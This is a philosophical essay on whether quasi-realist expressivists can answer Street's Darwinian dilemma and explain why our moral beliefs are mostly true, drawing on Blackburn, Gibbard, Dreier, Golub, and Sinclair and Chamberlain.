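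Blackburn can therefore reject "if my belief is stable, it is true" on moral grounds, as he rejects the prison guard's principle about beatings. Sinclair and Chamberlain say that the quasi-realist objects to letting one's own disapproval settle what is wrong, even after careful deliberation. Ann should disapprove of eating meat because of what happens to animals, not because her view is stable. She can then say the same about herself as about Ben, which removes the asymmetry.

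The historian can describe how a well-supported belief might be false, since the truth about the letter doesn't depend on what survives in the archives. A quasi-realist can't appeal to unseen moral facts in this way, but he can appeal to bad standards of improvement, which play the part of the fire in ethics. A man might think that beggars deserve their poverty and treat any sympathy he feels as a weakness to overcome. If he met a beggar and felt sorry for her, he would count the change in himself as a lapse. His belief is stable because his idea of improvement is so poor. Ann can see this about him, and she can wonder whether her own idea of improvement is poor in some way that she can't detect.

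Egan's supporters can ask what she is thinking when she wonders this. An expressivist has to say which state of mind it is. It can't be the suspicion that she would change her mind after an improvement by her present standards, because she is supposing that she wouldn't. One possibility is that it is a remaining lack of confidence. Suppose Ann is 90 per cent sure that eating meat is wrong. She then learns, somehow, that her belief is stable. If Egan is right about what quasi-realists must think, she should now be certain:

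P(eating meat is wrong, given that my belief that it is wrong is stable) = 1

If Blackburn is right, she may become 97 per cent confident and no more. The other 3 per cent is her doubt about her own standards. This makes clear what it means to say that she might be fundamentally mistaken, but only if expressivists can explain what it is to be 97 per cent sure of a moral claim. They can't just say that it is to disapprove fairly strongly, since a person may be certain that a small lie was wrong and hardly mind it.

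Philosophers still disagree about whether expressivists can explain this kind of doubt. Blackburn seems to be right that his account of how people question their opinions doesn't define error, and so doesn't by itself guarantee that anyone's stable beliefs are true. To answer Egan's challenge, though, expressivists still need a positive account of the doubt that remains.

### What the dispute does to the evolutionary argument

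A quasi-realist who accepted Egan's conclusion would have a simple answer to Street. He would think that his moral beliefs were bound to be true once he had finished improving them and they were stable. He would then have no coincidence to explain, even though natural selection had shaped both his attitudes and his standards of improvement. He would still have to show that his present beliefs were close to stable ones, but he could do that by gathering information and checking for inconsistency, which Street also recommends.

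With this answer, he would give up most of what he meant by mind-independence. He could still say that cruelty would be wrong even if he stably approved of it, but so could the subjectivist who ties "wrong" to our actual attitudes. Neither could allow that he, as he actually is, might have permanently settled on the wrong view. Street could welcome such a quasi-realist as someone who had taken her advice, at least about his own values. They would still disagree about Caligula, whom the quasi-realist would continue to call mistaken.

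If Blackburn is right, quasi-realists can still call moral truth mind-independent, but they must explain why our moral beliefs are reliable. Sinclair and Chamberlain observe that this reliability challenge would be easy to answer if our moral beliefs were infallible or determined the moral facts, and that quasi-realists reject both ideas because they conflict with ordinary moral thinking. Even our most careful moral beliefs could be false, so it makes sense to ask why they should generally be true, and Blackburn can't reply that they are true by their nature.

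His two replies from 2009 are also hard to reconcile. His reply to Egan requires that stable moral beliefs can be false, and the most natural way to make sense of this is to suppose that the person's standards of improvement are poor. But people apply the same standards to nearly all their moral beliefs. If Ann's standards are poor, they could affect her views on promises, punishment and the care of children as well as her view about meat, as happens with the man who treats sympathy as a weakness. The doubt about one belief then becomes a doubt about most of her moral beliefs, which is the kind of doubt that Blackburn dismisses as Cartesian when Street raises it.

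He could say that error on this scale is possible but very unlikely, because we value information, imagination and sympathy, and these are the right things to value. This position is consistent and does not rely on the claim that global doubt is unintelligible. But a realist who says that we were lucky to evolve with roughly the right values can take the same position, and she is just as entitled to it. To do better, a quasi-realist has to show either that nobody should expect moral beliefs to have the sort of explanation that beliefs about temperature have, or that he can explain their truth in some other way.

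## Whether moral truths that explain nothing need the same credentials

We have reason to expect an explanation of why our beliefs about temperature are accurate, because heat burns people who fail to notice it. Quasi-realists think moral facts had no such effect on our ancestors, and many realists agree, so perhaps moral beliefs don't need that kind of explanation. Gibbard took this view in "How Much Realism?", his answer to Street, which came out in the same 2011 volume as her paper.

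### Gibbard's weaker standards

Gibbard distinguishes two kinds of realist. A vast realist thinks moral facts are like any others and must meet the standards we apply to facts about our surroundings. If we know any moral facts, our best science should be able to explain in substantial detail how our judgements came to track them. Gibbard agrees with Street that science has no such explanation, so vast realism leads to scepticism. A tempered realist also believes in moral facts that don't depend on us, but holds them to weaker standards. She thinks we can know them without an explanation of that kind, and denies that the most basic moral truths could be beyond our grasp. Gibbard says a quasi-realist only has to copy the tempered realist.

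The two realists differ in how far they treat their own judgements as indicators. A driver infers from her fuel gauge that the tank is half full, and she would stop doing so if a mechanic told her that the needle points to the middle however much fuel is in the tank. A vast realist treats her conviction that pain is bad like the position of the needle, so she faces the same problem when Street tells her that evolution would have given her that conviction whether or not pain is bad. A tempered realist can say that pain is bad because of how it feels, without inferring this from her conviction.

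Nobody could entirely stop treating moral judgements as indicators. People distrust their own view of what a rival deserves when they are angry, and they ask advice from friends whose moral sense they trust. Gibbard allows for this, since his tempered realist only refuses to treat her judgements *fully* as indicators. He could also explain why she stops where she does. We know that anger distorts judgements about punishment because angry people choose punishments that seem too harsh to them a week later, and we side with the later verdict. But we have no better verdict against which to check the conviction that pain is bad.

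Silk suspected that Gibbard had picked standards weak enough for moral beliefs to meet. Stricter standards may be wrong, but Gibbard needs a reason for thinking so other than that moral beliefs fail them. Silk asked what other mind-independent facts have such relaxed standards, and why it should matter that moral judgements are, on Gibbard's theory, restrictions on plans. If Gibbard couldn't answer, he might in effect be conceding the argument to the sceptic and the antirealist.

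Gibbard (2009) had already explained, in *Evolving Moral Knowledge*, a lecture at the University of Kansas, why mathematics is not much help as an example of other facts held to weaker standards. Numbers don't cause anything either, but arithmetic is closely tied to things we can observe, and anyone who counts pebbles depends on it. Gibbard saw no great puzzle about how evolved creatures could grasp the clearly legitimate parts of mathematics. If he is right, those parts come close to meeting the strict standards, so they set no precedent for weaker ones.

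Gibbard argues in the lecture that normative concepts are directive, meaning that they evolved for use in deciding what to do. For example, someone who believes "either it's not yet noon or I must leave now" rules out thinking that noon has come while rejecting the plan to leave. Philosophers often say that beliefs are supposed to fit the world, while plans are supposed to make the world fit them. The belief that I must leave now works like a plan, because the world comes to fit it when I leave. We can add that the belief should fit the fact that I must leave now, but Gibbard finds it mysterious what in the world that fact would be. If he is right, we shouldn't judge moral beliefs as we judge fuel gauges, by whether they match the world.

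This only helps if we can understand plans without already understanding "must". Gibbard describes a man who gets disastrously drunk every Saturday and regrets it for the rest of the week. The man knows he will drink next Saturday, yet in Gibbard's sense he plans not to. A critic will say that what Gibbard calls a plan is just the man's belief that he must stay sober. The realist T. M. Scanlon has a similar case, in which someone firmly believes that she must phone her doctor immediately for a biopsy result but is too frightened to do it.

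Gibbard replies by describing how planning normally works. People think about a situation they might face, decide what to do in it, and then often do it, though appetite or dread can overpower them. He admits that a non-naturalist could give the same description and call the result a belief about reasons, and that the two might then be saying the same thing. But she would still have to show that her notion of a reason is intelligible, whereas he thinks plans are intelligible from the start.

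Gibbard's standards are therefore less arbitrary than Silk feared, because they fit an account of what moral judgements are for that Gibbard had been developing since his 1990 book *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings*. That account gives a reason not to expect our judgements to track moral truths, but it doesn't yet explain how they could be mostly right without doing so. The owner of a garden ornament shaped like a sundial might find that its shadow happens to give the right time. If she then learns that the maker meant it purely as decoration, she will understand why he never adjusted it for her garden, but its accuracy should surprise her more than it did before. Gibbard could object that the shadow has something to match, the time, while plans do not. But he also wants to say that our plans are mostly correct.

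Gibbard has some trouble saying how his view differs from the tempered realist's. He copies only her claims about knowledge, and he calls moral facts "quasi-facts" because he rejects her view that they are facts in the fullest sense. Quasi-realists who say everything the realist says risk becoming realists, but Lillehammer and Moller (2025), in *We can believe quasi-realism*, also describe the opposite worry, that those who stop short fail to explain what they set out to explain. Gibbard does stop short, but this is no failure if, as Sinclair and Chamberlain say, he only needs to vindicate ordinary moral practice, since few people outside philosophy think their view of cruelty needs support from biology.

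But second-class facts, which the term "quasi-fact" suggests, are hard to reconcile with the minimalist view that calling something a fact adds nothing to asserting it. Gibbard could define quasi-facts as facts that have no part in the best explanation of our beliefs. Calling moral facts quasi-facts would then mean that they lack the usual credentials, and he would still have to use his account of plans to explain why that doesn't matter.

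Some realists hold a view much like tempered realism, though they didn't adopt it to rescue expressivism. Golub reports that Dworkin thought beliefs about the physical world need a causal explanation because they concern things that can act on our nervous systems, whereas moral beliefs do not concern such things. Scanlon similarly denies that moral thought aims at "being in touch with the facts in a causal sense". Mähringer (2023), in *Reason monolithism*, calls views like Scanlon's "relaxed" realism and agrees that they escape Street's dilemma, but argues that they face a different Darwinian dilemma and that how robust their realism can be depends on their answer to it.

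Support from realists like Dworkin and Scanlon is awkward for Gibbard. It makes his weaker standards look less like a device for escaping Street's dilemma, but if realists are entitled to the same standards, nobody has to become an expressivist to get them. At most, Gibbard can say that he explains why the standards are weaker, whereas Dworkin and Scanlon appeal directly to the subject matter.

### Adding truth-talk to bare attitudes

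The sundial's shadow agrees with the time, and that agreement needs explaining. In *Quasi-Realism and the Problem of Unexplained Coincidence*, Dreier (2012) defends quasi-realists by arguing that they have no comparable agreement to explain. As Golub reconstructs the argument, it starts with people who have attitudes but whose language can only describe things. Dreier then adds ways to express those attitudes, one at a time, until these people talk much as we do. He challenges his opponents to say at which step the problem first appears.

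A village might go through these stages:

1. The villagers hate to see anyone kick a dog. They hate the idea even when they imagine a village where everyone, themselves included, enjoys it. They have words for dogs and for kicking but none that expresses this attitude.
2. They begin to shout "boo" at people who kick dogs.
3. They replace the shout with the sentence "kicking dogs is wrong", which they can use after "if" and combine with "not".
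4. They start saying "that's true" to agree with someone. This also lets them endorse everything their grandmother said without repeating it.
5. They say that kicking dogs would be wrong even if they all enjoyed it.
6. They say that most of their moral beliefs are true.

At the first stage, we could ask a biologist why the villagers hate dog-kicking, or ask the villagers to justify their hatred. Dreier thinks there is nothing else to ask, because nobody supposes that a bare dislike has to match an independent fact. The later stages only give the villagers new ways to express what they already felt. This includes the fifth stage, which a critic might single out because the villagers begin to talk of mind-independence there.

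The sixth stage sounds as if it introduces a coincidence. On a minimalist understanding of "true", though, it only collects claims of the form

the villagers believe that p, and p.

In the case of dogs, this becomes "we believe that kicking dogs is wrong, and kicking dogs is wrong". A villager who says this reports an attitude in the first half of the sentence and expresses it in the second. There seems to be no need to explain how the two halves came to match.

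Golub accepts that new forms of expression can't create a reliability problem, but he draws the opposite conclusion. He argues that the villagers clearly face such a problem at the sixth stage, so they must have faced it at the first. Minimalism counts an attitude as a belief if people can express it in sentences they call true or false, and Golub thinks the villagers' attitudes were already beliefs before anyone expressed them. On this view, quasi-realists had their own reliability problem from the beginning, rather than taking on the realists' problem when they learned to talk like realists.

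The villagers couldn't have raised the question at the first stage, but that proves little, since two flocks of sheep can be the same size before anyone learns to count. We can also raise it for them. A quasi-realist thinks they were right to hate cruelty to dogs, so he can ask how they came to hate it rather than love it.

Golub mentions an argument by Joshua Schechter that goes further. Even an old-fashioned expressivist, who never calls a moral judgement true, can admit that some attitudes are mistaken. If so, we can ask how people came to have mostly correct ones, and giving up talk of moral truth would not get rid of the problem.

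Dreier has a reply to at least part of this. If the word "true" is too thin to create a problem, so is the word "belief". Calling the villagers' hatred a belief can't by itself give it something to match. Golub therefore needs to show that the hatred could be wrong in a way that doesn't depend on what we call it.

Sinclair and Chamberlain try to show this by distinguishing between having an attitude and endorsing it. A person endorses an attitude if she takes it to be appropriate for herself and for others in her situation. Her brain chemistry might give her an attitude she doesn't endorse, or a psychological quirk might keep her from having one she does. For example, a man brought up to find it shameful for men to cry may have decided long ago that nothing is wrong with it and still feel contempt when his brother cries. Sinclair and Chamberlain say that endorsing an attitude is thinking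 it true, but merely having one is not. We can therefore ask why people mostly have attitudes that we endorse, and we can ask this about the villagers' attitudes from the first stage.

This example doesn't quite support Sinclair and Chamberlain's distinction. The man doesn't believe that it is wrong to cry, and his contempt is only a feeling he hasn't got rid of. If people have a moral belief only when they endorse the attitude, such leftover feelings are not false moral beliefs. But if having the attitude is enough for belief, by minimalism it is also enough for thinking the belief true, and their distinction disappears.

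Their distinction works better when the person who has the attitude is not the person assessing it. Ann can ask whether Ben's beliefs are right even though Ben endorses every one of them. She can also ask this about her future self. Sinclair and Chamberlain focus mainly on beliefs people would form after well-informed, impartial reflection. If Ann hasn't yet thought carefully about whether to report a friend's tax fraud, she doesn't know what she would conclude, so she can't yet endorse the conclusion. She can reasonably ask why careful thought should lead her to the right one.

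The same applies to the villagers. When one of them says "we believe that kicking dogs is wrong, and it is", the two halves agree almost automatically because they come from the same attitude. When Ann says it about them, she reports their attitude in the first half and expresses her own in the second. The two attitudes could easily have differed, so Dreier's construction doesn't remove the need for an explanation. It does show that a quasi-realist describes the match differently from a realist, as a match between the attitudes that people have, or would have after reflection, and the attitudes he endorses.

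According to Golub, Dreier thought the construction showed that quasi-realists are immune to the problem, but he still wanted to know why. He had reason to want more, because arguments that go by small steps can mislead. For example, no single day turns a child into an adult, but children still grow up. Dreier tentatively suggested that quasi-realists are immune because they can say what it is to have a moral thought without mentioning moral facts. This would also distinguish them from realists, and Simpson (2017) considers that way of drawing the distinction nearly correct. But the suggestion leaves open why moral facts that play no part in explaining our thoughts should raise less of a problem.

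### Whether evolution had anything to miss

Rocheleau-Houle answered that question in a 2018 objection to Street. In Street's analogy, Bermuda's location is fixed before the boat sets out, so the winds can carry the boat to it or past it. Similarly, if moral truths helped to explain our moral judgements, evolution could lead us towards them or away from them. But moral truths as quasi-realists understand them don't explain our judgements, so they gave evolution no fixed point to lead us towards or away from. Rocheleau-Houle concludes that Street shifts between two senses of "independent truth". Street uses the quasi-realist sense in the premise that quasi-realists accept, but she needs the realist sense when she asks whether evolution led us towards the independent truths.

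It may be true that the average family has 1.8 children, but someone who asks for that family's address has misunderstood the claim. If Street's question about evolution rests on the same kind of misunderstanding, quasi-realists needn't answer it.

The charge assumes that realists need moral truths to explain our judgements. Blackburn once described realists as holding that values help produce our beliefs about them, and many naturalists would agree. But the non-naturalists Street was targeting in 2006 generally deny it. If evolution could not have led us to miss moral truths that explain nothing, non-naturalists escape the dilemma too. A quasi-realist could welcome that result, but it would mean that Street's original argument fails against its main targets and that he has no advantage over them.

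Debunkers could also agree with Rocheleau-Houle that moral truths don't explain our judgements. Sinclair and Chamberlain observe that every debunking argument starts from the premise that the facts in question do not explain the beliefs about them. The lack of an explanatory connection is not reassuring by itself, so to defend the quasi-realist, Rocheleau-Houle also has to show that it is harmless in ethics.

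Dreier's suggestion could strengthen the argument. A non-naturalist's moral facts cause nothing, but she may still need them to explain what moral words mean. For her, "wrong" stands for a property that some acts have, and people who apply the word to acts without it say something false, however they came to say it. Evolution could then lead us away from the truth even though the truth had no effect on our ancestors. A quasi-realist explains the meaning of "wrong" by the attitude it expresses, so his account includes no such property for our judgments to get wrong.

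Minimalism makes this difference hard to state. A quasi-realist will also say that "wrong" stands for wrongness and that some acts have this property. Golub (2017) argues in *Expressivism and realist explanations* that if we understand the relevant notions in the minimalist way, expressivists and realists need not disagree about any of the explanations that philosophers have used to separate them. These include explanations of what moral thoughts are about.

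The charge that Street uses two senses of "independent truth" faces the same difficulty. Golub raises this difficulty against Matthew Bedke, who argued that quasi-realists avoid the non-naturalist's problem because they are not committed to anything metaphysically robust. Someone who accepts minimalism about every subject doesn't recognise a more robust kind of truth, so he regards his own commitment to moral truth as robust as any commitment could be. He can hardly accuse Street of slipping into a sense of "truth" that he thinks nobody can understand. To make the charge, he would have to limit his minimalism, or describe the second sense in terms of what explains our beliefs, and that description would make non-naturalists safe from the dilemma again.

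Not all quasi-realists agree that moral truths explain nothing. People say things like "the staff were angry because the pay cut was unfair", and quasi-realists want to vindicate such remarks. Sinclair and Chamberlain say that in an explanation like this, a moral word picks out the ordinary feature that the speaker thinks makes it apply. A speaker who thinks the cut was unfair because it fell only on the lowest paid is therefore saying that the staff were angry because it fell only on the lowest paid. According to Golub, Gibbard also accepts some causal explanations that mention normative facts. They could still agree with Rocheleau-Houle that such facts explain nothing beyond what the ordinary features explain, but a naturalist realist, who identifies moral facts with ordinary ones, could say that too.

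A quasi-realist can restate most of Street's argument using only the first sense of "truth", which counts against the claim that it depends on a second. He thinks that it would be wrong to kill another man's children even if everyone approved. He accepts that if we had evolved like lions, we might well have approved, though he would add that this would have been a terrible way to be. He also accepts that natural selection favoured attitudes because they helped our ancestors to reproduce, not because they were decent. These are biological claims and moral claims that express his attitudes, so none of them requires a realist's moral facts.

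The restatement also shows that evolution could have led us to mistaken moral beliefs. Consider a couple who met because one of them took the wrong train, and who are sure they are right for each other. They needn't explain how chance picked out the right partner, because they would admit that if they had met other people, those people might have been right for them instead. The quasi-realist can't say this about cruelty. He thinks it would have been wrong however we had evolved, and that our lion-like counterparts would have been mistaken. He therefore judges every possible history by the same standard, which is all the fixity Street needs, even if he holds that standard without having discovered it.

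Unlike a subjectivist, a quasi-realist can't explain why we have the right attitudes by saying that our attitudes make things right. Denying that they do is what makes his moral convictions worth calling mind-independent, but it also leaves a gap between attitudes and truth. Rocheleau-Houle can't close that gap without weakening those convictions.

The argument becomes weaker when Street concludes that we are probably hopeless at recognising moral truths. In the quasi-realist's terms, this means that our attitudes are probably bad, and he can answer with Blackburn that their history alone doesn't show this. If he still thought of moral truth as a target he couldn't see, he might worry that his attitudes had missed it. But on his own view, he can look for the right answer about cruelty only by considering cruelty and what it does.

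Rocheleau-Houle has found a weakness in Street's inference to "hopeless", but Golub is right that we can still ask for an explanation. A quasi-realist who thinks that people usually get moral questions right when they think carefully can still ask why they do. Golub thinks the question can be answered, as long as we don't require the kind of answer we have for temperature.

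## Whether quasi-realists can explain why our moral beliefs are mostly true

Golub thinks quasi-realists must explain why our moral beliefs are mostly true, and that they can. Sinclair and Chamberlain agree and try to give a fuller explanation. They first distinguish this task, which is to answer a reliability challenge, from answering a debunking argument. A debunking argument has a conclusion, for example that our moral beliefs are unjustified, while a reliability challenge is only a question about why beliefs we take to be mostly true turned out that way.

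Suppose a woman picks wild mushrooms for her family every autumn and nobody has ever fallen ill. Her son-in-law can ask how she identifies the safe ones without doubting that she can. Her answer can draw on anything she knows about mushrooms, including which ones are poisonous, because he has already granted that she gets them right. But if he became convinced that she had no possible way of telling, he might begin to doubt her judgment, and his question would have become the start of a debunking argument. Sinclair and Chamberlain allow that a request for an explanation can lead to a debunking argument in this way. They add that failing to explain why our moral beliefs are mostly true could count against a theory even if it left those beliefs justified.

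### What needs explaining

The question of why our moral beliefs are mostly true could be about the beliefs we hold now or about our method of forming them. Sinclair and Chamberlain think the question about method is the more interesting one in ethics. They ask why beliefs formed through well-informed, impartial reflection are generally true, including beliefs that nobody has formed yet. A quasi-realist can ask this even if he thinks that most present moral beliefs are false, perhaps because people have hardly thought about them. Blackburn's reasons for particular beliefs don't answer the question, since they don't explain why reflection should lead to true beliefs in new cases.

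Schechter's *Five Kinds of Epistemic Arguments Against Robust Moral Realism* distinguishes the question of how our methods produce true beliefs from the question of how we came to have such methods. For example, a mushroom picker's method works because she rejects anything with white gills and a cup at the base of the stem, which are marks of several deadly species. She came to have a reliable method because her grandmother taught it to her, and families with worse rules tended to poison themselves.

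Schechter thinks moral realists can plausibly explain how our methods work. Perhaps our minds contain roughly correct principles, such as that causing pointless suffering is wrong, and we apply them to cases. He thinks it is much harder for realists to explain how we came to have correct principles. In his view, they can't explain our reliability just by explaining why we hold our moral beliefs and, separately, why certain moral claims are true.

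Schechter also thinks our reliability calls for an explanation. Any particular sequence of twenty coin tosses has odds of about one in a million, but twenty heads in a row needs explaining in a way that a jumbled sequence does not. If realists are right that our moral beliefs could have been largely false, their being largely true is more like the run of heads. He is writing about realism, but quasi-realists also say that our moral beliefs could have been largely false.

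### Golub's answer

Golub suggests a quasi-realist could say that people are more likely to form true moral beliefs when they know the relevant facts, deliberate carefully, keep their biases in check and have had a good upbringing. The quasi-realist could add that evolution may have helped too, by leaving us with tendencies to dislike pain and to value reciprocity. Since pain is bad and reciprocity is good, those tendencies brought us closer to the truth. This explanation improves on defending our beliefs one at a time, because it traces many true beliefs to a few tendencies.

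It might still seem a matter of luck that we have those tendencies. Some philosophers think that to rule out luck, an explanation must show that our beliefs are sensitive and safe. Beliefs are sensitive if they would have been different had the truth been different, and safe if they could not easily have been false. Golub replies that basic moral truths couldn't have been different, so our beliefs count as sensitive. They also seem safe, because our ancestors would have had to evolve very differently for us not to mind pain. The point about sensitivity adds little, because any explanation could appeal to the necessity of moral truths in the same way.

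Golub doubts that an explanation has to rule out luck. Doctors explain a patient's paresis, a brain disease, by her untreated syphilis, even though only about a quarter of people with latent untreated syphilis develop paresis. Our moral beliefs could likewise have been unlikely to turn out true, and there could still be an explanation of why they did.

However, Golub concedes that quasi-realists can't explain why disliking pain and valuing reciprocity are tendencies that lead to the truth. They have to accept this link as a brute fact, one with no further explanation. We can explain more about why our beliefs about temperature are mostly true, because we can describe how heat affects our nerves.

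Golub argues that this difference shouldn't trouble us, because moral concepts don't have the function of tracking facts of any kind. This is a claim about why people have them, and Golub thinks it helps quasi-realists more than the claim that moral judgements resemble desires. A judgement could resemble a desire and still have the function of tracking something.

Golub contrasts ethics with astrology. An astrologer might explain her reliability by saying that people have certain stable habits of mind, and that these habits happen to match the basic astrological facts. Nobody should accept this explanation. Golub's reason is that astrological concepts probably come from mental mechanisms whose function is to detect agents or causes, so we can fairly ask how the stars affect the astrologer's mind. If moral concepts have no such function, it is a mistake to ask how moral facts affect our minds.

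This is a good reason not to expect a causal explanation, but a weaker reason to stop asking why we have the right tendencies. People can wonder about that without imagining that moral facts affect anybody's mind, simply by noticing that we could have had other tendencies and been wrong. Golub himself says in a note that other tendencies would have been just as compatible with the function of moral thought, which is to coordinate what people do. So that function can't explain why we have tendencies that lead to the truth.

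### From suffering to true beliefs

Sinclair and Chamberlain agree that quasi-realists can't give a tracking explanation, but they think quasi-realists can say more than Golub does about why careful reflection works. Their explanation has three steps.

1. Whether acts are right or wrong generally depends on certain natural features, such as whether they cause pain.
2. Well-informed, impartial reflection generally makes us aware of those features.
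3. When we become aware of them in this way, we generally form appropriate moral beliefs in response.

If all three are true, people who reflect carefully will mostly form their moral beliefs in response to the features that make those beliefs true.

Suppose, for simplicity, that only suffering matters morally. A farmer castrates piglets without pain relief because his father told him that they hardly feel it. One year he reads what vets have found, watches the piglets after castration and tries to ignore how much money he saves by not using pain relief. He learns that they suffer a good deal and comes to think that the practice is wrong. If their suffering makes it wrong, his new belief is true, and he holds it because of what makes it true.

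The farmer then reflects on 100 practices in the same way. If he learns the facts about suffering in 90 cases and responds appropriately in nine tenths of those, at least 81 of his verdicts will be true. But how well reflection works is partly an empirical question. Sinclair and Chamberlain mention that detached reflection might obscure lived experience. If the farmer learned the relevant facts in only 30 cases, and responded appropriately at the same rate, the explanation would account for 27 true verdicts.

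The claim that acts are wrong because they cause suffering is itself a moral claim. On a quasi-realist view, someone who makes it is saying that people ought to base their moral attitudes on suffering rather than, say, hearsay. She could come to think that this was a mistake and that other features matter. She would then have to admit that the explanation had failed, and that 81 was only the number of verdicts that met a mistaken standard.

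Sinclair and Chamberlain welcome the fact that their explanation could fail in these ways, because quasi-realists, unlike constructivists, don't want any method of moral thinking to be infallible.

Sinclair and Chamberlain defend their use of a moral assumption by pointing out that nobody could explain why our empirical beliefs as a whole are mostly true without some empirical assumptions, such as that people have eyes. It would therefore be unfair to ask why all our moral beliefs taken together are mostly true and forbid any moral assumptions in the answer.

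That seems right, but an explanation can use permissible assumptions and still leave out what we wanted to know. Sinclair and Chamberlain say that the features that make acts right or wrong connect moral beliefs to moral truth, so their explanation doesn't rely on a brute link between the two. That connection explains how careful reflection works and why it works better than repeating what one's father said.

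It doesn't explain how we came to respond to the right features. Evolution and upbringing may explain why the farmer minds suffering, and the moral assumption is that suffering matters, but together these don't explain why people mind what matters. Golub accepted that link as brute. Sinclair and Chamberlain come close to admitting this in a note, where they call their account the last word quasi-realists can offer. Like Golub, they think people ask for more only because they expect ethics to be like other subjects.

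### The grass-counter's version

Now imagine a being with coherent values whose only concern is that blades of grass get counted. It thinks acts are right if they help with the counting and wrong if they hinder it. It reflects carefully, surveying meadows, studying droughts, and giving a blade counted by a stranger the same weight as one it counted itself. It learns how acts affect the counting and responds as its standard requires, coming to disapprove, for example, of picnics in uncounted meadows. If it does as well as the farmer, at least 81 of its 100 verdicts will be true by its own standard, and it can use the same three steps to explain why.

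A being that values counting grass can be as modest about its moral beliefs as we are. It knows that it might miscount, and it sometimes wonders whether it should have been counting moss too. If its ancestors found food by counting grass, its values may be as stable as our dislike of pain. A society of such beings could also use moral language to coordinate, perhaps by deciding who counts which meadow. Their moral concepts would then have no more of a tracking function than ours, so they could use Golub's reply too.

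The explanation does rule out some people. Sinclair and Chamberlain borrow from Blackburn the idea of forming moral beliefs "true-to-form", which means forming them in response to the features one takes to make them correct. A magistrate might think that a sentence should depend only on the harm done, but give longer sentences to defendants with a certain accent. He can't truthfully say that he responds to the features he thinks matter. The three steps therefore rule out the many people who don't live up to their own standards, but not someone like the grass-counter, who lives up to a bad one.

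Sinclair and Chamberlain can reply that the grass-counter's first step is false. If a child were bleeding in the meadow, the grass-counter would care only that blood made the blades harder to count. Quasi-realists can say that it is wrong about this, because they are allowed to make moral assumptions and don't have to persuade it. An explanation also isn't discredited because someone could give a false one with the same structure. An inventor might say that magnets will keep his machine running for ever, but that is no objection to the usual explanation of how an electric motor works.

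This is a fair reply, but the inventor's machine will stop, and he will have to explain why. The grass-counter need not face any such failure. If it ignored the child, it would have no regrets, and its later reflections would confirm its view.

The value of the explanation therefore depends on what the farmer wants explained. He already thinks that suffering matters, so if he wonders why he should trust his own careful thinking more than his father's opinion, the explanation gives him a good answer. He might instead wonder why people came to care about suffering when other creatures could have cared only about grass. Biology can explain why we care about suffering, but the three steps only assume that we are right to care.

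### When a shared cause leaves a coincidence

Sinclair and Chamberlain point out that their explanation resembles realists' third-factor explanations, so it may have the same weaknesses. Bhogal criticizes such explanations in *What's the Coincidence in Debunking?*, arguing that two things can have a common cause and still match by coincidence.

Suppose two people in different houses each toss a coin once a day, and their coins match every day for thirty days. The odds against this are about a billion to one. The Big Bang is a common cause of all the tosses, but nobody would think this makes the match less of a coincidence. Bhogal adapts another example from Lando. A boy throws two balls too high, they collide, and each hits a piano on a different balcony. Both balls strike a high A. The collision explains each note, but it is still a coincidence that the notes are the same.

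Scientists take such coincidences seriously. The microwave radiation left over from the early universe has almost exactly the same temperature, 2.725 kelvin, in regions too far apart ever to have affected each other. In some versions of the Big Bang theory, the state of the early universe explains the temperature in each region but leaves it a coincidence that the temperatures match. Bhogal says cosmologists treated this as a powerful reason to reject those versions.

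His target is the robust realist, who thinks that moral facts are independent of us and not reducible to natural facts. Still, the piglets' suffering plays much the same role in Sinclair and Chamberlain's explanation as the collision does in the story of the pianos. The suffering both leads the farmer to disapprove of the practice and makes the practice wrong.

The two cases differ slightly. If the balls had collided a little differently, they would probably have struck different notes. If the piglets had suffered less, the practice would have been less wrong and the farmer would have disapproved of it less. So given that he minds suffering and that suffering makes acts wrong, it is not a coincidence that his beliefs about the piglets and the other practices are true. But nothing in the explanation accounts for both of those general facts. Bhogal's objection seems to succeed at that general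 level, which is also where Golub's link was brute.

Dustin Locke objects to a similar kind of explanation in *Darwinian Normative Skepticism*. Some philosophers say that natural selection favoured reliable moral dispositions, but not because they were reliable. Similarly, a shop that hires people tall enough to reach the top shelf may end up with several good basketball players, though it didn't choose them for their skill. Locke calls these philosophers' explanation the "minimalist" response to Street (unrelated to minimalism about truth) and argues that it is unacceptable in principle. Golub's evolutionary explanation looks like an example of it. On Golub's account, creatures that disliked pain took better care of themselves, so natural selection favoured them, and disliking pain happened to lead to true moral beliefs.

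Schafer (2016), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments, Explanatory Structure, and Anti-Realism*, quotes an example from Locke that illustrates the worry. Jack has never studied physics, but Martians have brainwashed him into believing that protons cause certain streaks, choosing protons because they liked the sound of the word. If protons do cause the streaks, the Martians have given Jack a reliable disposition, but not because it was reliable. Once Jack learns where the disposition came from, he should stop trusting it.

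Schafer replies that Jack should give up his beliefs about protons because he already knows a lot about how people come to have reliable beliefs about physics, and being brainwashed by Martians isn't one of the ways. We have no similar knowledge about moral beliefs that doesn't rely on some of those beliefs, as Vavova also argued. This is a good reply to someone who says we should give up our moral beliefs, but it is less help to someone who has to explain why they are true. Even if Jack were entitled to keep his beliefs about protons, he would still have no idea why the Martians' taste in words had led him to the truth.

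### Whether realists can say the same

A realist can accept all three of Sinclair and Chamberlain's steps unchanged. Golub likewise says that realists can use the explanations he offers to quasi-realists. But a realist who uses them is left with the same gap. As Schafer describes it, she eventually reaches a basic moral truth, such as that pain is bad, and has no explanation of why it fits what evolution led us to care about.

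Schafer thinks this should make realism somewhat less probable, but not by enough to make us distrust our moral beliefs. Almost every theory of the world leaves some connections unexplained, and a realist may need to leave only a few. He adds that many antirealists have the same difficulty, much as Berker argued about constructivists. Someone who thinks that things are valuable because we approve of them still has to explain how she came to believe the right theory of value.

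Schafer remarks that quasi-realists won't be tempted by that kind of theory, and otherwise sets them aside. He had already compared them with realists in "Quasi-Realism, Projectivism, and the Explanatory Challenge", a chapter in *Pragmatism, Law, and Language*. According to Rondel's *Book Review* (2014) of the collection, Schafer considers realists' difficulty in explaining our reliability and argues that quasi-realists are better placed in at least one respect.

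Quasi-realism may leave less unexplained than realism does, because a quasi-realist can describe the world completely without saying that anything is wrong. A realist's complete description includes both that people mind suffering and that suffering makes acts wrong. These match, and she can't explain why. A quasi-realist can describe the same people, including their evolution, upbringing and moral standards, without mentioning that suffering makes acts wrong. If he adds that it does, he is making a moral judgement, not completing the description. He can then admit that his only explanation of why people's standards match his own moral judgement is the history that led both him and them to mind suffering.

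The same description would cover the grass-counter. It would explain why the being and the farmer each consider themselves reliable, and why neither could convince the other. The quasi-realist can still call the grass-counter mistaken, but he would do so from his own moral standpoint.

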